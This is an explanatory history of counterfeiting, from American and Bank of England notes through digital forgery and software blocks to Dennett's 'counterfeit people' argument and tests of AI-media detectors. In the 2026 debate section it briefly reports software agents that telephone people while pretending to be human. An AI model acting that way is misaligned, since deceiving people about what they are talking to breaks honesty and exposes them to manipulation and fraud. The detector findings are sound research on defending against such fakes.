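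The arrangement suited both sides. The publisher got his descriptions from the people who seized the fakes, so he no longer had to wait for a cashier in Vermont to write to him. He did not quote prices for doubtful banks, so no banker had a reason to bribe him. The idea lasted well into the next century. In 1942 the Secret Service and the Federal Reserve sent every bank a card index of known counterfeits, with a new card for each new fake.

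### Design, policing or uniformity

No one measured the share of fakes in circulation before or after the change, and the estimates for the 1860s are unreliable, so the evidence that counterfeiting fell is indirect. Weber relies on an 1873 letter from a Boston cashier who was also secretary of the bankers' association for suppressing counterfeiting. The cashier knew of no counterfeits of his own bank's notes and estimated that people had presented no more than $250 in counterfeits of other banks' notes in the past year. But Boston was an easy case, since the Suffolk's clerks had missed very few fakes there in the 1840s, before there was a national currency or a Secret Service.

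Historians mostly credit the police for the decline in counterfeiting. Stephen Mihm, interviewed for BackStory's *Bridge for Sale*, said that between 1865 and 1900 the Secret Service protected the currency "phenomenally well." The summary of Johnson's history *Illegal Tender* by NCJRS (1995), a federal criminal justice library, credits the service with virtually eliminating counterfeiting over time.

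The three explanations are hard to separate by date because the common designs, the tax and the Secret Service all arrived within about three years. But each affects a different variable. Better engraving raises the forger's cost of making a fake (c), policing raises the forger's expected punishment (L), and uniformity lowers the holder's cost of checking a note (k).

Uniform designs greatly reduced k, the cost of checking a note. National banks issued notes in nine denominations, replacing more than ten thousand earlier designs, and in November 1874 the $5, $10 and $20 notes made up 82 per cent of their value. A shopkeeper could learn three designs and recognise most of what came over his counter. In the invented example from the first section, checking a note at a cost of 10 cents was worthwhile only for notes above $6.25. If familiar designs cut the cost to 1 cent, checking is worthwhile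 for any note above 63 cents. For a $5 note, checking becomes worthwhile once one note in 400 is false, instead of one in 40.

Uniform designs and the federal guarantee also undercut most of the old frauds. Most of the kinds of fake that Gwynne and Day counted were altered or spurious notes. Spurious designs were now easy to spot because every bank's notes looked alike. When a national bank failed, the Treasury still paid $5 for its $5 note, so nobody sold such notes cheaply and a forger gained nothing by changing the bank's name on one. Forgers could still raise a note's value, but a banker writing in *Merchants' Magazine* in 1863 pointed out that if every $10 note carried the same picture, even "the poorest judge of money" would notice the wrong one.

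Uniformity, however, made close copies more profitable. Weber notes the argument that similar designs gave counterfeiters economies of scale. If the forger with the hypothetical $400 plate could pass only 200 notes, the plate cost him $2 a note. If he copied a design that people accepted from Maine to Texas and passed 10,000, it cost him 4 cents a note. Policing mattered most against forgers working on that scale, because they needed a good plate and a network of passers in several states, and operatives who seized the plate stopped the whole issue.

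Engraving by itself probably contributed least to the decline in forgery. Private bank-note companies had already made good plates for state banks. Greenbacks, issued from 1862, had green ink, intricate designs and a single issuer, but forgers still copied them. Forged greenbacks still received a front-page notice in 1870, more than four years after the Secret Service was founded. This evidence suggests that uniform notes and the Treasury's guarantee ended altered and spurious notes, and that the Secret Service then reduced the trade in copies over several decades.

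### Shortages in the South and West, and power in New York

The law of 1864 capped national bank notes at $300 million. Banks in the states that had organised early took most of this, and other regions went short. In July 1870 Congress added $54 million, reserved for states with less than their share. By November the Comptroller, Hulburd, had 250 further applications to open banks, all from the South and West, with a combined capital of $27 million. He doubted the demand was that large, because some applicants only wanted to keep rivals out of a town and others were speculating. He thought fewer than half of the proposed banks would ever open. Congress removed the cap in January 1875.

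The system also tied the country's banks to New York. A country bank could count money deposited with a city bank as part of its reserve, and city banks paid interest to attract these deposits. In 1870 New York's banks paid $2.5 million of the $6.5 million in interest that all national banks paid on deposits. Hulburd warned that the safety of the whole country might one day depend on "the ability of a single bank in New York City" to repay its country depositors.

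In September 1873 several New York banking houses that had lent heavily to railroads failed. Country banks called for their money, and the city's banks stopped paying out currency. Banks in most other leading cities followed, and payments did not fully resume until November. The Treasury guaranteed national bank notes but not deposits, so noteholders were safe and depositors were not. For some days certified checks, which a bank had promised to pay, were worth up to 3 per cent less than greenbacks, a discount like the one Congress had been trying to remove from notes.

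The system also had smaller drawbacks. After 1879 national banks could not issue notes below $5, so people needed other money for change. Dye's readers in the 1880s had to recognise greenbacks, silver certificates and national bank notes, each with its own pictures. These kinds of paper money did not share a common design for each value until June 10, 1929, when the Treasury put a series of physically smaller notes into general circulation. Dillistin records that someone found a counterfeit $10 note within fifty days.

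## The Bank of England's one- and two-pound notes, 1797 to 1821

England had a dominant issuer of paper money, the Bank of England, long before the United States had one. Country banks also issued notes, but those of the Bank, a private company founded in 1694, came closest to a national currency. The first known forgery dates from 1758. According to an account that Dillistin quotes, a Stafford linen draper named Richard Vaughan had twenty false notes made and left them with a young woman to convince her that he was rich. Between 1797 and 1824 the Bank received more than a quarter of a million forged notes.

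### Small notes in a hurry

From 1795 the war with France and imports of grain after bad harvests drained the Bank's gold. In February 1797 some 1,400 French troops landed in Wales. They were soon defeated, but rumours of invasion sent people to their banks to exchange notes for coin. By February 27 the Bank's reserve had fallen below £1 million (Crosby 2013, *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery*), and the Bank stopped redeeming its notes. An act of May 3 confirmed the suspension for a limited time, but Parliament kept renewing it until 1821. Historians call these years the Restriction period.

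Because people were hoarding gold, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for everyday payments. According to Adam's *Inimitable notes* (2023), the Bank's smallest note until then had been £5, worth over £500 today. Most working people had never needed to know what a banknote looked like, and now they received their wages and change in notes.

The notes were of poor quality. The Bank issued more than 700,000 in the month after the crisis, and often re-engraved worn plates to print them faster. The plates were copper, and the Bank needed at least fifty at a time to keep up the supply of small notes. Genuine notes therefore differed from one another, as American ones had before Perkins's steel plates. Using a single design for the whole country did little to make checking easier, but it let a forger sell copies of one plate anywhere in England. At the Lancaster trials of 1809, a witness said a prisoner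 had boasted that he could buy enough forged small notes in Birmingham to load a jackass.

### A quarter pound of tea

In November 1817 William King, a grocer in Chelsea, accepted a £1 note from a stranger for a quarter pound of tea. His wife reproached him for giving the man change, but King replied that the note had the watermark. Then he heard a whistle in the street, went out, and found his customer with two other men, one of whom said, "Well, we have done them cleverly." A greengrocer nearby had just sold the same amount of tea for another £1 note. King and the greengrocer's shopman caught the customer, Stephen Clifton, and the court sentenced him to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony in Australia.

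In *Taking Money from Strangers*, Barker and Green (2021) collected reports of traders being passed forged notes, drawn from *The Times* and the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. They found that shopkeepers judged the customer as well as the note. Traders asked neighbours and their household for an opinion, and preferred customers who seemed to have some connection with the district. A shopkeeper who accepted a fake had little chance of getting his money back, and he risked a criminal charge if he passed it on. But if he refused notes from strangers, he lost much of his trade.

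### The Bank as prosecutor

Forging a Bank of England note had been punishable by death since 1697, and knowingly passing one, known as "uttering", since 1725. The Bank prosecuted these cases privately, using its own solicitors and investigators. In 1801 it obtained an act, drafted by its solicitors, that made knowing possession of forged notes a separate crime punishable by fourteen years' transportation. The Bank could now charge a person with both a capital crime and possession, and offer to drop the capital charge.

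McGowen's *Managing the Gallows* (2007) cites Charles Cottu, a French visitor who watched the Bank's lawyer ask prisoners in open court whether they would plead guilty to possessing forged notes. If a prisoner agreed, the lawyer told the jury that he would call no witnesses on the capital charge, and they acquitted the prisoner of it. Cottu thought this humane. But refusing the offer was dangerous, and the Bank could prosecute again even after an acquittal. Mary Robinson refused in December 1820 and the jury acquitted her. The Bank prosecuted her over another note in 1821, and this time she pleaded guilty and was transported to Australia for fourteen years. Sir James Mackintosh, a member of Parliament who campaigned against the death penalty for forgery, complained that the power of mercy had passed from the Crown to the Bank.

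According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Mackintosh told the Commons in February 1818 that the Bank had brought four prosecutions for forgery in the fourteen years before the Restriction and 438 in the fourteen years after it began. An 1850 article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, gives 870 prosecutions from 1797 to the end of 1817. Barker and Green, citing McGowen's research, give 2,131 for 1797 to 1824. Together these totals suggest roughly 430 prosecutions from 1811 to 1817 and 1,260 from 1818 to 1824.

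| Period | Prosecutions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1783 to 1797 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 1797 to 1811 | 438 | 31 |
| 1811 to 1817 | about 430 | about 60 |
| 1818 to 1824 | about 1,260 | about 180 |

The number of forged notes also peaked late. McGowen's total of 259,369 for 1797 to 1824 averages about 9,300 a year, but there were about 31,000 in 1817 alone, according to the Great Britain Philatelic Society's *Bank Note Duty*.

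Nobody knows exactly how many people were hanged for these crimes. The Bank of England's *Freshfields Prison Correspondence 1781-1840* puts the number at over 300, whereas Adam, the curator of the Bank's museum, writes that over 300 were sentenced to death between 1797 and 1817. Adam's wording is safer, because some of the condemned were reprieved. In 1817 the Bank asked for mercy for Ann Lord, condemned at Lancaster for selling forged notes, after she gave a detailed account of makers and dealers. McGowen could find no count of executions in the Bank's huge archive, although the Bank kept thorough statistics on trials. He thinks the Bank avoided counting them so as not to support the charge that it decided who would hang.

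This gap also affects the figures for single years. Crosby, using the Bank's published return, reports 142 prosecutions in 1817, with 95 people convicted and 32 executed. The Bank did not record executions, so the 32 were probably people condemned to death and the 95 people convicted of possession, which would leave 15 acquitted. On that reading, three-quarters of those found guilty avoided a death sentence because they were convicted of the lesser charge. Mackintosh counted fifty executions for forgery in the three years from 1816.

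### Why hanging did not stop it

There was only one prosecution for about every 120 forged notes that reached the Bank, and nearly all the defendants had passed notes, not made them. So L, the expected punishment in the forger's calculation, was smaller than the threat of hanging would suggest.

In July 1818 the government appointed a commission of seven, including the scientists Joseph Banks and William Wollaston, to look for ways to prevent forgery. In its report of January 1819, printed in Hansard, the commission rejected the common belief that poor and unskilled people were forging notes all over the country. It concluded that the great mass of forged small notes came from "a very few plates only," made in one part of the country by skilled men with plenty of capital. The courts constantly convicted people for passing forged notes but hardly ever convicted a maker. The commission suspected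 the local police of negligence and recommended a very large reward for the conviction of a forger.

A maker of forged notes with thousands to sell ran little risk on each one, and he could replace any passer the Bank caught. When a Bristol alderman wrote in 1804 that a condemned man had named a maker, the Bank's solicitors replied that the name was not much help unless someone could catch the maker.

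*Household Words* argued that the gallows had failed because each year's hangings were followed by as many the next year, but forgery might have been worse without punishment. An introduction to the convicts' letters on British History Online credits the Bank with "keeping the lid on" the worst of the epidemic, though it may never have mastered it. Some of the rise in prosecutions also reflects the Bank's effort. Even so, passers faced extreme penalties while makers were nearly safe, which left the supply of forged notes intact.

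### When the experts disagreed

To convict someone of uttering, the Bank had to prove that the note was forged and that the prisoner knew it. It relied on its own inspectors and engravers to prove the forgery. At the trial of a French forger in 1797, the Bank's engraver, Garnett Terry, testified that he could swear a £2 note was false only because of a single mark that the Bank put on genuine notes and changed every month. The mark worked because forgers did not know about it, but keeping it secret meant that shopkeepers could not use it to check notes.

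Terry's evidence also weakened the Bank's case on the second point. If its engraver needed a secret mark to recognise a forgery, a prisoner could hardly have recognised it by looking. The prosecution had to use a prisoner's conduct, such as the whistles and the matching purchases of tea in Chelsea, to prove that the prisoner knew the notes were forged.

The inspectors also made mistakes. *Household Words* tells of a Bank inspector named Christmas, whose evidence at Haverfordwest in Wales helped to condemn thirteen people. The next morning an acquaintance showed him a £1 note, which he examined in good light, with his spectacles on, and called a forgery. His colleagues at the Bank then declared it genuine, and the thirteen were respited. The same article, on a page reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, also describes the Bank accepting a forged note. Early in 1818 a London shopkeeper, suspicious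 of a nervous customer, sent her £10 note to the Bank, which gave his assistant ten £1 notes for it. Within half an hour a distressed clerk came to say the note was forged and to ask for another. The shopkeeper refused, so the Bank bore the loss, as the US Supreme Court would later have required of an American issuer. The magazine was campaigning against the death penalty some thirty years after the events, and it may have embellished both stories.

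The RSA's *The Society versus forgery* reports that by 1818 people doubted that the Bank's own inspectors could identify every fake. Jurors who shared that doubt were being asked to hang someone on the word of the prosecutor's employee. On December 5 that year, an Old Bailey jury first found John Williams and William Connor guilty of using a forged £1 note, then said they did not believe the main part of the evidence. The judge told them they ought to acquit, according to *Acquittals for one pound notes* from William Godwin's Diary. If the reading of the 1817 figures above is right, only about one defendant in ten was acquitted in 1817, so juries turned against the Bank late in the period.

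Public anger went beyond individual verdicts. *The Age of Paper* (Shin, 2025) describes critics who thought the notes belonged to the people who used them, and who therefore denied that the Bank alone could decide which were authentic. In 1819 the caricaturist George Cruikshank published a mock banknote showing eleven men and women hanging from a gibbet. It also shows ships, which stand for transportation, and is signed by Jack Ketch, a nickname for the hangman. Cruikshank objected that the Bank had people hanged or transported over notes that were "easily imitated."

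### The search for an inimitable note

Inventors offered the Bank better notes from the start. In 1797 Alexander Tilloch, a newspaper owner, proposed a printing plate that leading London engravers, including William Blake, thought nobody could copy. The Bank turned him down after Terry made a copy. According to Hansard, General Thornton, a member of Parliament, protested in April 1818 that artists had judged Terry's imitation too bad to deceive anyone. But the commission reported that the public was often taken in by "very miserable imitations," so Terry's copy might still have passed in a shop.

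The commission reviewed 108 plans that the Bank had already received and proposals from about seventy other people. It ruled out any process whose main merit was secrecy. It also rejected designs that ordinary engravers could copy quickly and cheaply, because if a few gangs could supply so many forgeries, a few more would soon learn to copy the new pattern. It judged about twelve plans ingenious but impractical or inferior to others. It found nine worth closer study and kept one on trial.

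They also warned that a distinctive new mark could do harm if forgers learned to copy it, as King had done with the watermark, because people would look for the mark and stop examining the rest of the note. Mackintosh was astonished that the commissioners had counted public carelessness as an obstacle. In a debate that Hansard dates to January 28, 1819, he argued that any solution had to allow for carelessness, and that a security feature was useless unless a hasty, inattentive person would notice it. William Courtenay, one of the commissioners, answered that they still expected to produce a note extremely difficult to imitate.

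The Society of Arts, a body that encouraged inventions, held its own inquiry and in 1819 recommended a combination of improvements, including steel plates, which would print twenty to thirty times as many notes as copper ones, and geometrical patterns engraved by machine. One contributor suggested putting real peacock feathers in the paper. The Bank did not act on the report.

The Bank funded a design by the printers Applegath and Cowper, made up of complicated geometrical patterns in several colours. It gave them secure rooms in its building and a steam engine, and its paper makers installed special machinery, according to British Notes' *The Search for the Inimitable Note*. When the Bank had its engravers try to copy the result, they produced almost indistinguishable notes. The design was also so intricate that people found it hard to read. Hansard reports that in February 1821, when a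 member asked in the Commons about rumours that the plan had failed, the commissioner Davies Gilbert replied that designs that at first seemed impossible to copy had turned out not to be.

John Curwen, the member who had asked, wanted a note that was too expensive and difficult for forgers to copy, though he did not expect one that was impossible to copy. The RSA, as the Society of Arts is now called, likewise criticises the Bank for pursuing perfection over useful improvements. The criticism is fair for steel plates, which would have made genuine notes more alike. It is weaker for elaborate engraving, given the commission's findings about the forgers. Gangs with plenty of capital could spread the price of a plate over thousands of notes, as forgers of America's uniform notes later could, so only a very large increase in the cost of copying would have driven them out of business.

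In the end the Bank kept its old design and changed the paper. The paper maker William Brewer created a watermark of wavy horizontal and vertical lines, which Adam says was too complex and costly for most counterfeiters to attempt.

### Back to gold

Mackintosh had said from the beginning that the inquiry would either find a way to make forgery harder or show that the only safe course was to return to payment in gold. After the January 1819 report, he thought a return to gold was plainly the only safe course. He blamed Parliament for extending the Restriction in 1816, when gold's market price was less than 1 per cent above its official price and the return would have been easy. He had argued a year before the report that a legislature that tempted people into crime shared their guilt.

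Crosby attributes the government's return to gold to inflation and war debt, not to the outcry over the hangings. The Bank resumed full payment on May 1, 1821 and recalled the £1 and £2 notes. It stopped prosecuting people for possession of forged notes in the same year. When it briefly issued small notes again, it resumed these prosecutions, and McGowen found four cases in 1826 and one in 1829. These cases are too few to show how much forgery there was, but they fit Mackintosh's view that the crime followed the small notes.

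Withdrawing the £1 and £2 notes did not protect the larger ones, which forgers had also been copying. In Barker and Green's Old Bailey sample, £1 and £2 notes made up 51 per cent of the 197 notes described, and most of the rest were £5 and £10 notes. But people used larger notes less often and had more reason to examine them, as the first section explains, and Brewer's watermark now made them harder to copy.

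The Bank could withdraw its small notes because it had rebuilt the gold reserve it lacked in 1797, so people who had taken £1 notes for their wages could be paid in coin. Coins could be forged too, and in 1818 Mackintosh had asked for the number of prosecutions for false coining so that the House could compare the two kinds of money. Forging banknotes remained a capital crime until 1832, according to The Victorian Web, eleven years after the Bank withdrew the small notes that had led to most of the death sentences for the crime.

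## Currency detection in colour copiers and image software

In 1819 a British commission blamed most forged notes on a few gangs with good plates. Colour copiers spread in the 1980s, followed by scanners and inkjet printers, and forgers no longer needed plates. They had once needed technical skill, a press, special inks and high-grade paper, according to a 2003 Treasury report available on the New York Fed's website. By then someone with rudimentary computer skills could make a passable note. The Treasury's next report, published by the Federal Reserve in 2006, put the cost of the equipment at under $300.

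### Printing at home

The Treasury also worked out how much of the fake money Americans had accepted came from inkjet printers, and how many printing operations the Secret Service had closed.

| Fiscal year | Inkjet share of fakes passed, by value (per cent) | Printing operations closed | Of these, inkjet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.5 | 153 | 29 |
| 1996 | 3 | 198 | 101 |
| 1997 | 19 | 435 | 321 |
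| 1998 | 43 | 616 | 547 |
| 1999 | 40 | 677 | 651 |
| 2000 | 47 | 551 | 527 |
| 2001 | 39 | 651 | 608 |
| 2002 | 36 | 555 | 528 |
| 2003 | 43 | 477 | 456 |
| 2004 | 54 | 469 | 453 |
| 2005 | 52 | 611 | 598 |

Including notes from copiers and laser printers raises the share for 2005 to 56 per cent, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). Of the fakes that police in the United States seized before anyone could spend them, 46 per cent were digital. Later counts, which combine passed and seized notes, give about 54 per cent for fiscal 2006, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Technology Boosts Counterfeit Circulation* (2007), and nearly 60 per cent of the $88.7 million recovered in fiscal 2013, according to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014).

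The National Research Council describes the typical home forger as a young adult, with a median age of perhaps 18, who prints a few $20 notes at a time and spends them in person or through friends. Because these forgers print notes only when they want to spend them, they have no stockpile for the police to find. This helps explain why, after 2000, police seized a much smaller share of fake dollars before they reached the public than they had in the 1970s.

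Cheap printers also brought back the raised note. Nextgov reports that a woman pleaded guilty after scrubbing the ink off $5 bills and printing $50 and $100 designs on the paper, which felt right because it was genuine.

### Features that a scanner cannot copy

A scanner records a flat image of a note from one angle, lit from the front. Central banks therefore added features that a scan cannot capture. A watermark appears when someone holds the note up to the light, and colour-shifting ink changes when they tilt it. Intaglio printing, which forces paper into the lines of an engraved plate, leaves ridges that a finger can feel. The United States put such features into a new $100 note in 1996 and began another series in October 2003. The European Central Bank (ECB) teaches people to "feel, look and tilt."

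The National Research Council wanted every such feature to be visible, usable without equipment, and known to the public. In 1819 Mackintosh had similarly insisted that a shopkeeper in a hurry must be able to notice the mark. After a publicity campaign for the new $20 note, 85 per cent of Americans recognised its features. People can also detect excellent forgeries by touch. A cash handler who thought the paper felt wrong was the first to detect the "supernote," a near-exact copy of the dollar that the US government attributes to North Korea.

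In 2002 the Federal Reserve Banks found 23 fakes per million among $100 notes of the 1996 design and 183 per million among older ones. This comparison overstates the new design's advantage, because genuine old notes were leaving circulation and fakes made up a larger share of the old notes that remained. The value of old-design fakes fell from $6.8 million to $1.4 million between 1996 and 2002, even as their rate more than doubled. But old notes stayed valid, so forgers could keep copying the easier design.

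Banks and police have also had an online successor to the bank-note reporter since March 1999. A user enters the details of a suspect note, and the Secret Service's site either identifies it as a known fake or displays instructions to examine it and call an office. Only approved users can log in, so forgers cannot use the site to learn which flaw exposed their notes. The makers of the three-legged horse learned of their flaw from a printed detector. The online list still omits fakes that nobody has reported.

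### Blocking the image

Central banks also tried to stop machines from copying notes. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group on colour copiers and scanners, according to Currency News. It grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has 36 members, mostly central banks, from 35 countries. In May 2000 the G10 governors authorised work on a system to deter forgery on personal computers, and in March 2004 they announced that they had developed one, the Counterfeit Deterrence System.

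The system relies on a signal, developed by the American company Digimarc, that central banks hide in the artwork of genuine notes. When software finds the signal in an image, it stops processing the image. Many copiers instead recognise the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many of the world's banknotes. Neither mark helps shopkeepers, who cannot see the hidden signal and have no reason to look for the rings.

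Adobe built the system into its image editor, Photoshop. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that the program will not open detailed images of banknotes, and that the company added the block at the central banks' request. The block became public knowledge in January 2004. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that other imaging programs and many digital copiers already used the technology, and that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise it.

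Central banks have no authority over software companies, so they had to ask them to include the detection system. In 2004 the ECB pressed for EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to include it, as The Irish Times reported in *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group describes adoption as voluntary and credits the companies with recognising the harm of counterfeiting. Adoption also caused them little trouble. Adobe said the check slowed Photoshop by only a fraction of a second, and few customers need to edit a detailed scan of a banknote.

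People who need to edit images of money have complained about Photoshop's block since 2004. That year customers filled Adobe's message boards with protests about censorship, and some feared that the company would next block copyrighted or adult pictures, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. Adobe answered that this was "not a step down the road towards Adobe becoming Big Brother." It admitted that the block also stops lawful uses and said that each country's central bank should supply images for those, ITWeb reported. Hyperallergic's *What Happens When You Try to Photoshop Money* describes how Photoshop rejected a picture of a Canadian $5 note on which someone had drawn Spock. In a post on Adobe's user forum, *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, Ripps objected that the 2026 version went far beyond US law, which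 allows one-sided illustrations of money under certain conditions.

Nobody knows how much forgery the blocks prevented. The National Research Council had no doubt that they deter casual counterfeiters, but warned that they were not a complete defence against a determined one. Inkjet notes made up 43 per cent of the fakes passed in fiscal 2003, before the news about Photoshop came out, and 52 per cent in fiscal 2005. The share might have risen further without the blocks, but these figures don't show whether it would have.

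### How many fakes circulate now

In *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, Judson (2025) puts the number of fakes in the United States in fiscal 2023 at about one for every 80,000 genuine notes, and at most one for every 40,000. The figure of one in 10,000 that Quercioli and Smith cite matches an official estimate from 2005 data.

Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, attributes part of the fall in the estimated share of counterfeits to better notes and public education. Some of it comes from her method, because she is now more confident that a fake usually lasts only about a month before someone catches it. The amount of fake money that Americans accepted in a year rose from $39.7 million in fiscal 2000 to $102 million in 2023, but the stock of genuine currency grew much faster.

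Nearly 90 per cent of counterfeit notes of $20 or less are poor prints that Judson thinks anyone could catch with a minimal check. Some shops choose not to catch them because they would rather lose $20 than have a cashier confront a customer.

The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 444,000 fakes withdrawn during the year, or 14 per million genuine notes. This rate isn't directly comparable with the similar American figure, because the ECB counts fakes found over a year and Judson estimates how many are circulating at one moment. Measured over a year, the American total is about $89 of fakes per $1 million of currency in the country, assuming half of all dollars are abroad, but that rate is by value and the ECB's is by number of notes.

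Even low counterfeiting rates matter because people can lose trust in banknotes long before fakes are common. When fakes reached 300 per million among Canadian $100 notes, as many as 11 per cent of merchants stopped accepting the denomination, according to the National Research Council.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

Few people now examine a $20 note before accepting it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this fact in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an argument about AI published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. Dennett (2023) began from the idea that societies punish forging money severely because it undermines the trust they depend on. He wrote that AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who pass for real ones online. Whoever controls these systems can manipulate people, who readily treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and democracy depends on citizens who are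 not misinformed. Even reliable tests would do damage, he argued, because friends and relatives would have to quiz one another whenever they talked online.

Dennett wanted the law to punish both making counterfeit people and "passing along" counterfeit people, much as English law had punished both forging banknotes and passing forged ones. He modelled his marking scheme on the EURion constellation. AI companies would put a nearly indelible mark in what their systems produce, and makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects the mark and interrupts with a warning. Anyone who removed a mark, or passed on a product without one, would face "horrific penalties." AI companies would be liable for any misuse of their systems without proof of negligence or intent, and their executives would risk life in prison. Dennett expected liability insurers to keep the companies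 careful.

The comparison with currency has a basic flaw. A central bank puts its mark on genuine notes and wants copiers to find it, but Dennett's mark would be on the fake, so it would depend on the cooperation of the forger, or at least of the company whose tool the forger used. A copier can look for a pattern that protected notes share, but human faces, voices and sentences have no such pattern. Software could therefore warn people about marked output, but the lack of a mark would not show that a message came from a human.

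Models that anyone can download widen this gap, because users can change the code to leave out the marking. Once one person publishes a version that doesn't mark its output, thousands of others can use it. Central banks needed only a limited number of companies to agree, and each forger still had to buy a machine made by one of them.

Dennett granted that the currency system was not foolproof and claimed only that almost no one would find it worth the effort to defeat. On this view, marking would be worthwhile even if it stopped only casual impostors. Fake notes do remain rare, even though scanned banknotes can travel over the internet to people who could not have made the scan themselves, as the Treasury pointed out in 2003. But a person who downloads a picture of a $20 note still has to print it on something that feels like money, and an AI-written message has no paper to feel. Judson credits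 the notes themselves and public education for the low rate of fakes, and the evidence for the effect of blocking is thin, so Dennett may have borrowed the weaker part of the system.

Dennett's answer to downloadable models would be liability, including for "the products of their products." A company cannot control what strangers do with a model once they have a copy, so such a rule would probably stop companies from publishing models at all. Whether that counts for or against the rule depends on how much good open models do, which he did not discuss.

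Photoshop's block on banknote scans inconveniences a few designers and artists, but a ban on AI that passes for human could also restrict satire and fiction, and software cannot reliably tell a parody from a fraud. Adobe could restrict its own product as it liked, but in the United States a law that imposed similar restrictions would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Supporters of such a law can reply that a duty to disclose forbids no content, since a chatbot could still say anything as long as its user knew it was a machine.

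On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal philosopher John Danaher questioned the history behind the argument. He wrote that rulers often punished coin forgers because forgery threatened their own power, and that many rulers debased the coinage themselves to pay for wars. He suspected that some educated people fear counterfeit people because AI erodes their advantage at work, and pointed to early studies in which less skilled workers gained most from AI. He also questioned how long watermarks would remain effective. But he accepted that AI could manipulate people, whatever the motives of those who worry about it, and attributed that threat more to AI in general than to its resemblance to a person.

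Other readers accused Dennett of contradicting his own philosophy. He had long held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, so a convincing chatbot might not seem counterfeit. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, defenders replied that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. Someone can think a chatbot has beliefs and still want a law against it posing as human.

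### The debate in 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026) that events have proved Dennett right. He cites software agents that telephone people while pretending to be human, and a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a fake video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. He wants a federal law against presenting machine output as human. It would bar chatbots from using the first person and ban fakes of living people's voices and images without their consent, with exceptions for obvious parody. His examples are anecdotes, but the rules he proposes govern conduct, so they don't depend on a perfect mark.

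Congress has addressed a narrower problem with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Several states have passed or proposed broader rules, and Marcus complains that the federal government is trying to weaken states' power to regulate AI.

Lawmakers have adopted disclosure rules more readily than Dennett's criminal penalties. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person, according to Tech Policy Press. California has a similar law with stricter rules for minors. The exception for obvious cases may exempt well-known systems such as ChatGPT, and disclosure offers little to users of AI companions, who may already know that they are talking to a machine. These laws apply to chatbot providers, whereas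 Dennett's plan also needed the makers of phones, computers and televisions to install the software that would display the warning.

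## AI detectors and forensic teams

Forgers have no reason to obey disclosure laws or to leave a generator's marks on a fake. AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made or changed a file, work without forgers' cooperation because they search for traces that generating software leaves by accident.

### How a detector learns

To build a detector, developers gather thousands of genuine and generated files and label each one. A neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, gives each file a score between 0 and 1. Training software changes those numbers slightly so that fakes score higher and genuine files lower, and repeats this until the scores stop improving. The developers then set a threshold, often 0.5, and the detector flags any file that scores above it.

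*SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, sorts 51 detectors of fake faces by the clues they use. Some look for flaws within a single frame, such as a badly blended edge, and others for changes between frames that a camera would not record. A few analyse how quickly brightness varies across the image, or compare lip movements with the voice. All but six crop the picture to the face first, so they cannot assess footage without a face, such as a video of an explosion.

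Generators with similar designs leave similar traces, according to *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023). A detector trained on some generators therefore does well on similar ones and much worse on others. The gap remains with current software. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the B-Free detector scored 98.9 out of 100 on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion but 72.1 on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Retraining it on another collection of images raised the GPT-Image-2 score only to 76.4.

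A detector can also learn the wrong difference between genuine and fake images. If the genuine training images are mostly street scenes and the fakes mostly portraits, it may learn to recognise portraits. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, guarded against this by generating each fake from a description of a real picture. Their collection has 1.43 million images, with fakes from 42 generators. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than chance. A detector called RINE had an AUC of 97 per cent on an older test collection and 44 per cent on the hardest images in the new one, after processing.

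That processing imitated what happens to pictures online, where platforms shrink and recompress them and users crop, filter and screenshot them. Gushchin and colleagues applied up to five of 35 kinds in a row. On the hardest images, the best ready-made detector had an AUC of 55 per cent, and the best one retrained on their collection had 75 per cent. Repeated JPEG compression mostly made detectors miss fakes, while newer compression methods based on neural networks mostly made them flag genuine pictures as fake.

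### Tests on media from the internet

Le and colleagues tested 16 of the detectors they had reviewed. On 196 fakes they had made with seven known tools, the best two detectors averaged above 98 per cent. They then tested the detectors on 1,896 clips from Reddit, YouTube, TikTok and the Chinese site Bilibili, of which 1,383 were fakes made with unknown tools. No detector reached an AUC of 70 per cent. One had an AUC of only 39 per cent, which means it tended to rate genuine clips as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

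Some of the same detectors scored above 84 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But a program that called every clip fake would also have scored 84 per cent, because nearly three-quarters of the clips were fake.

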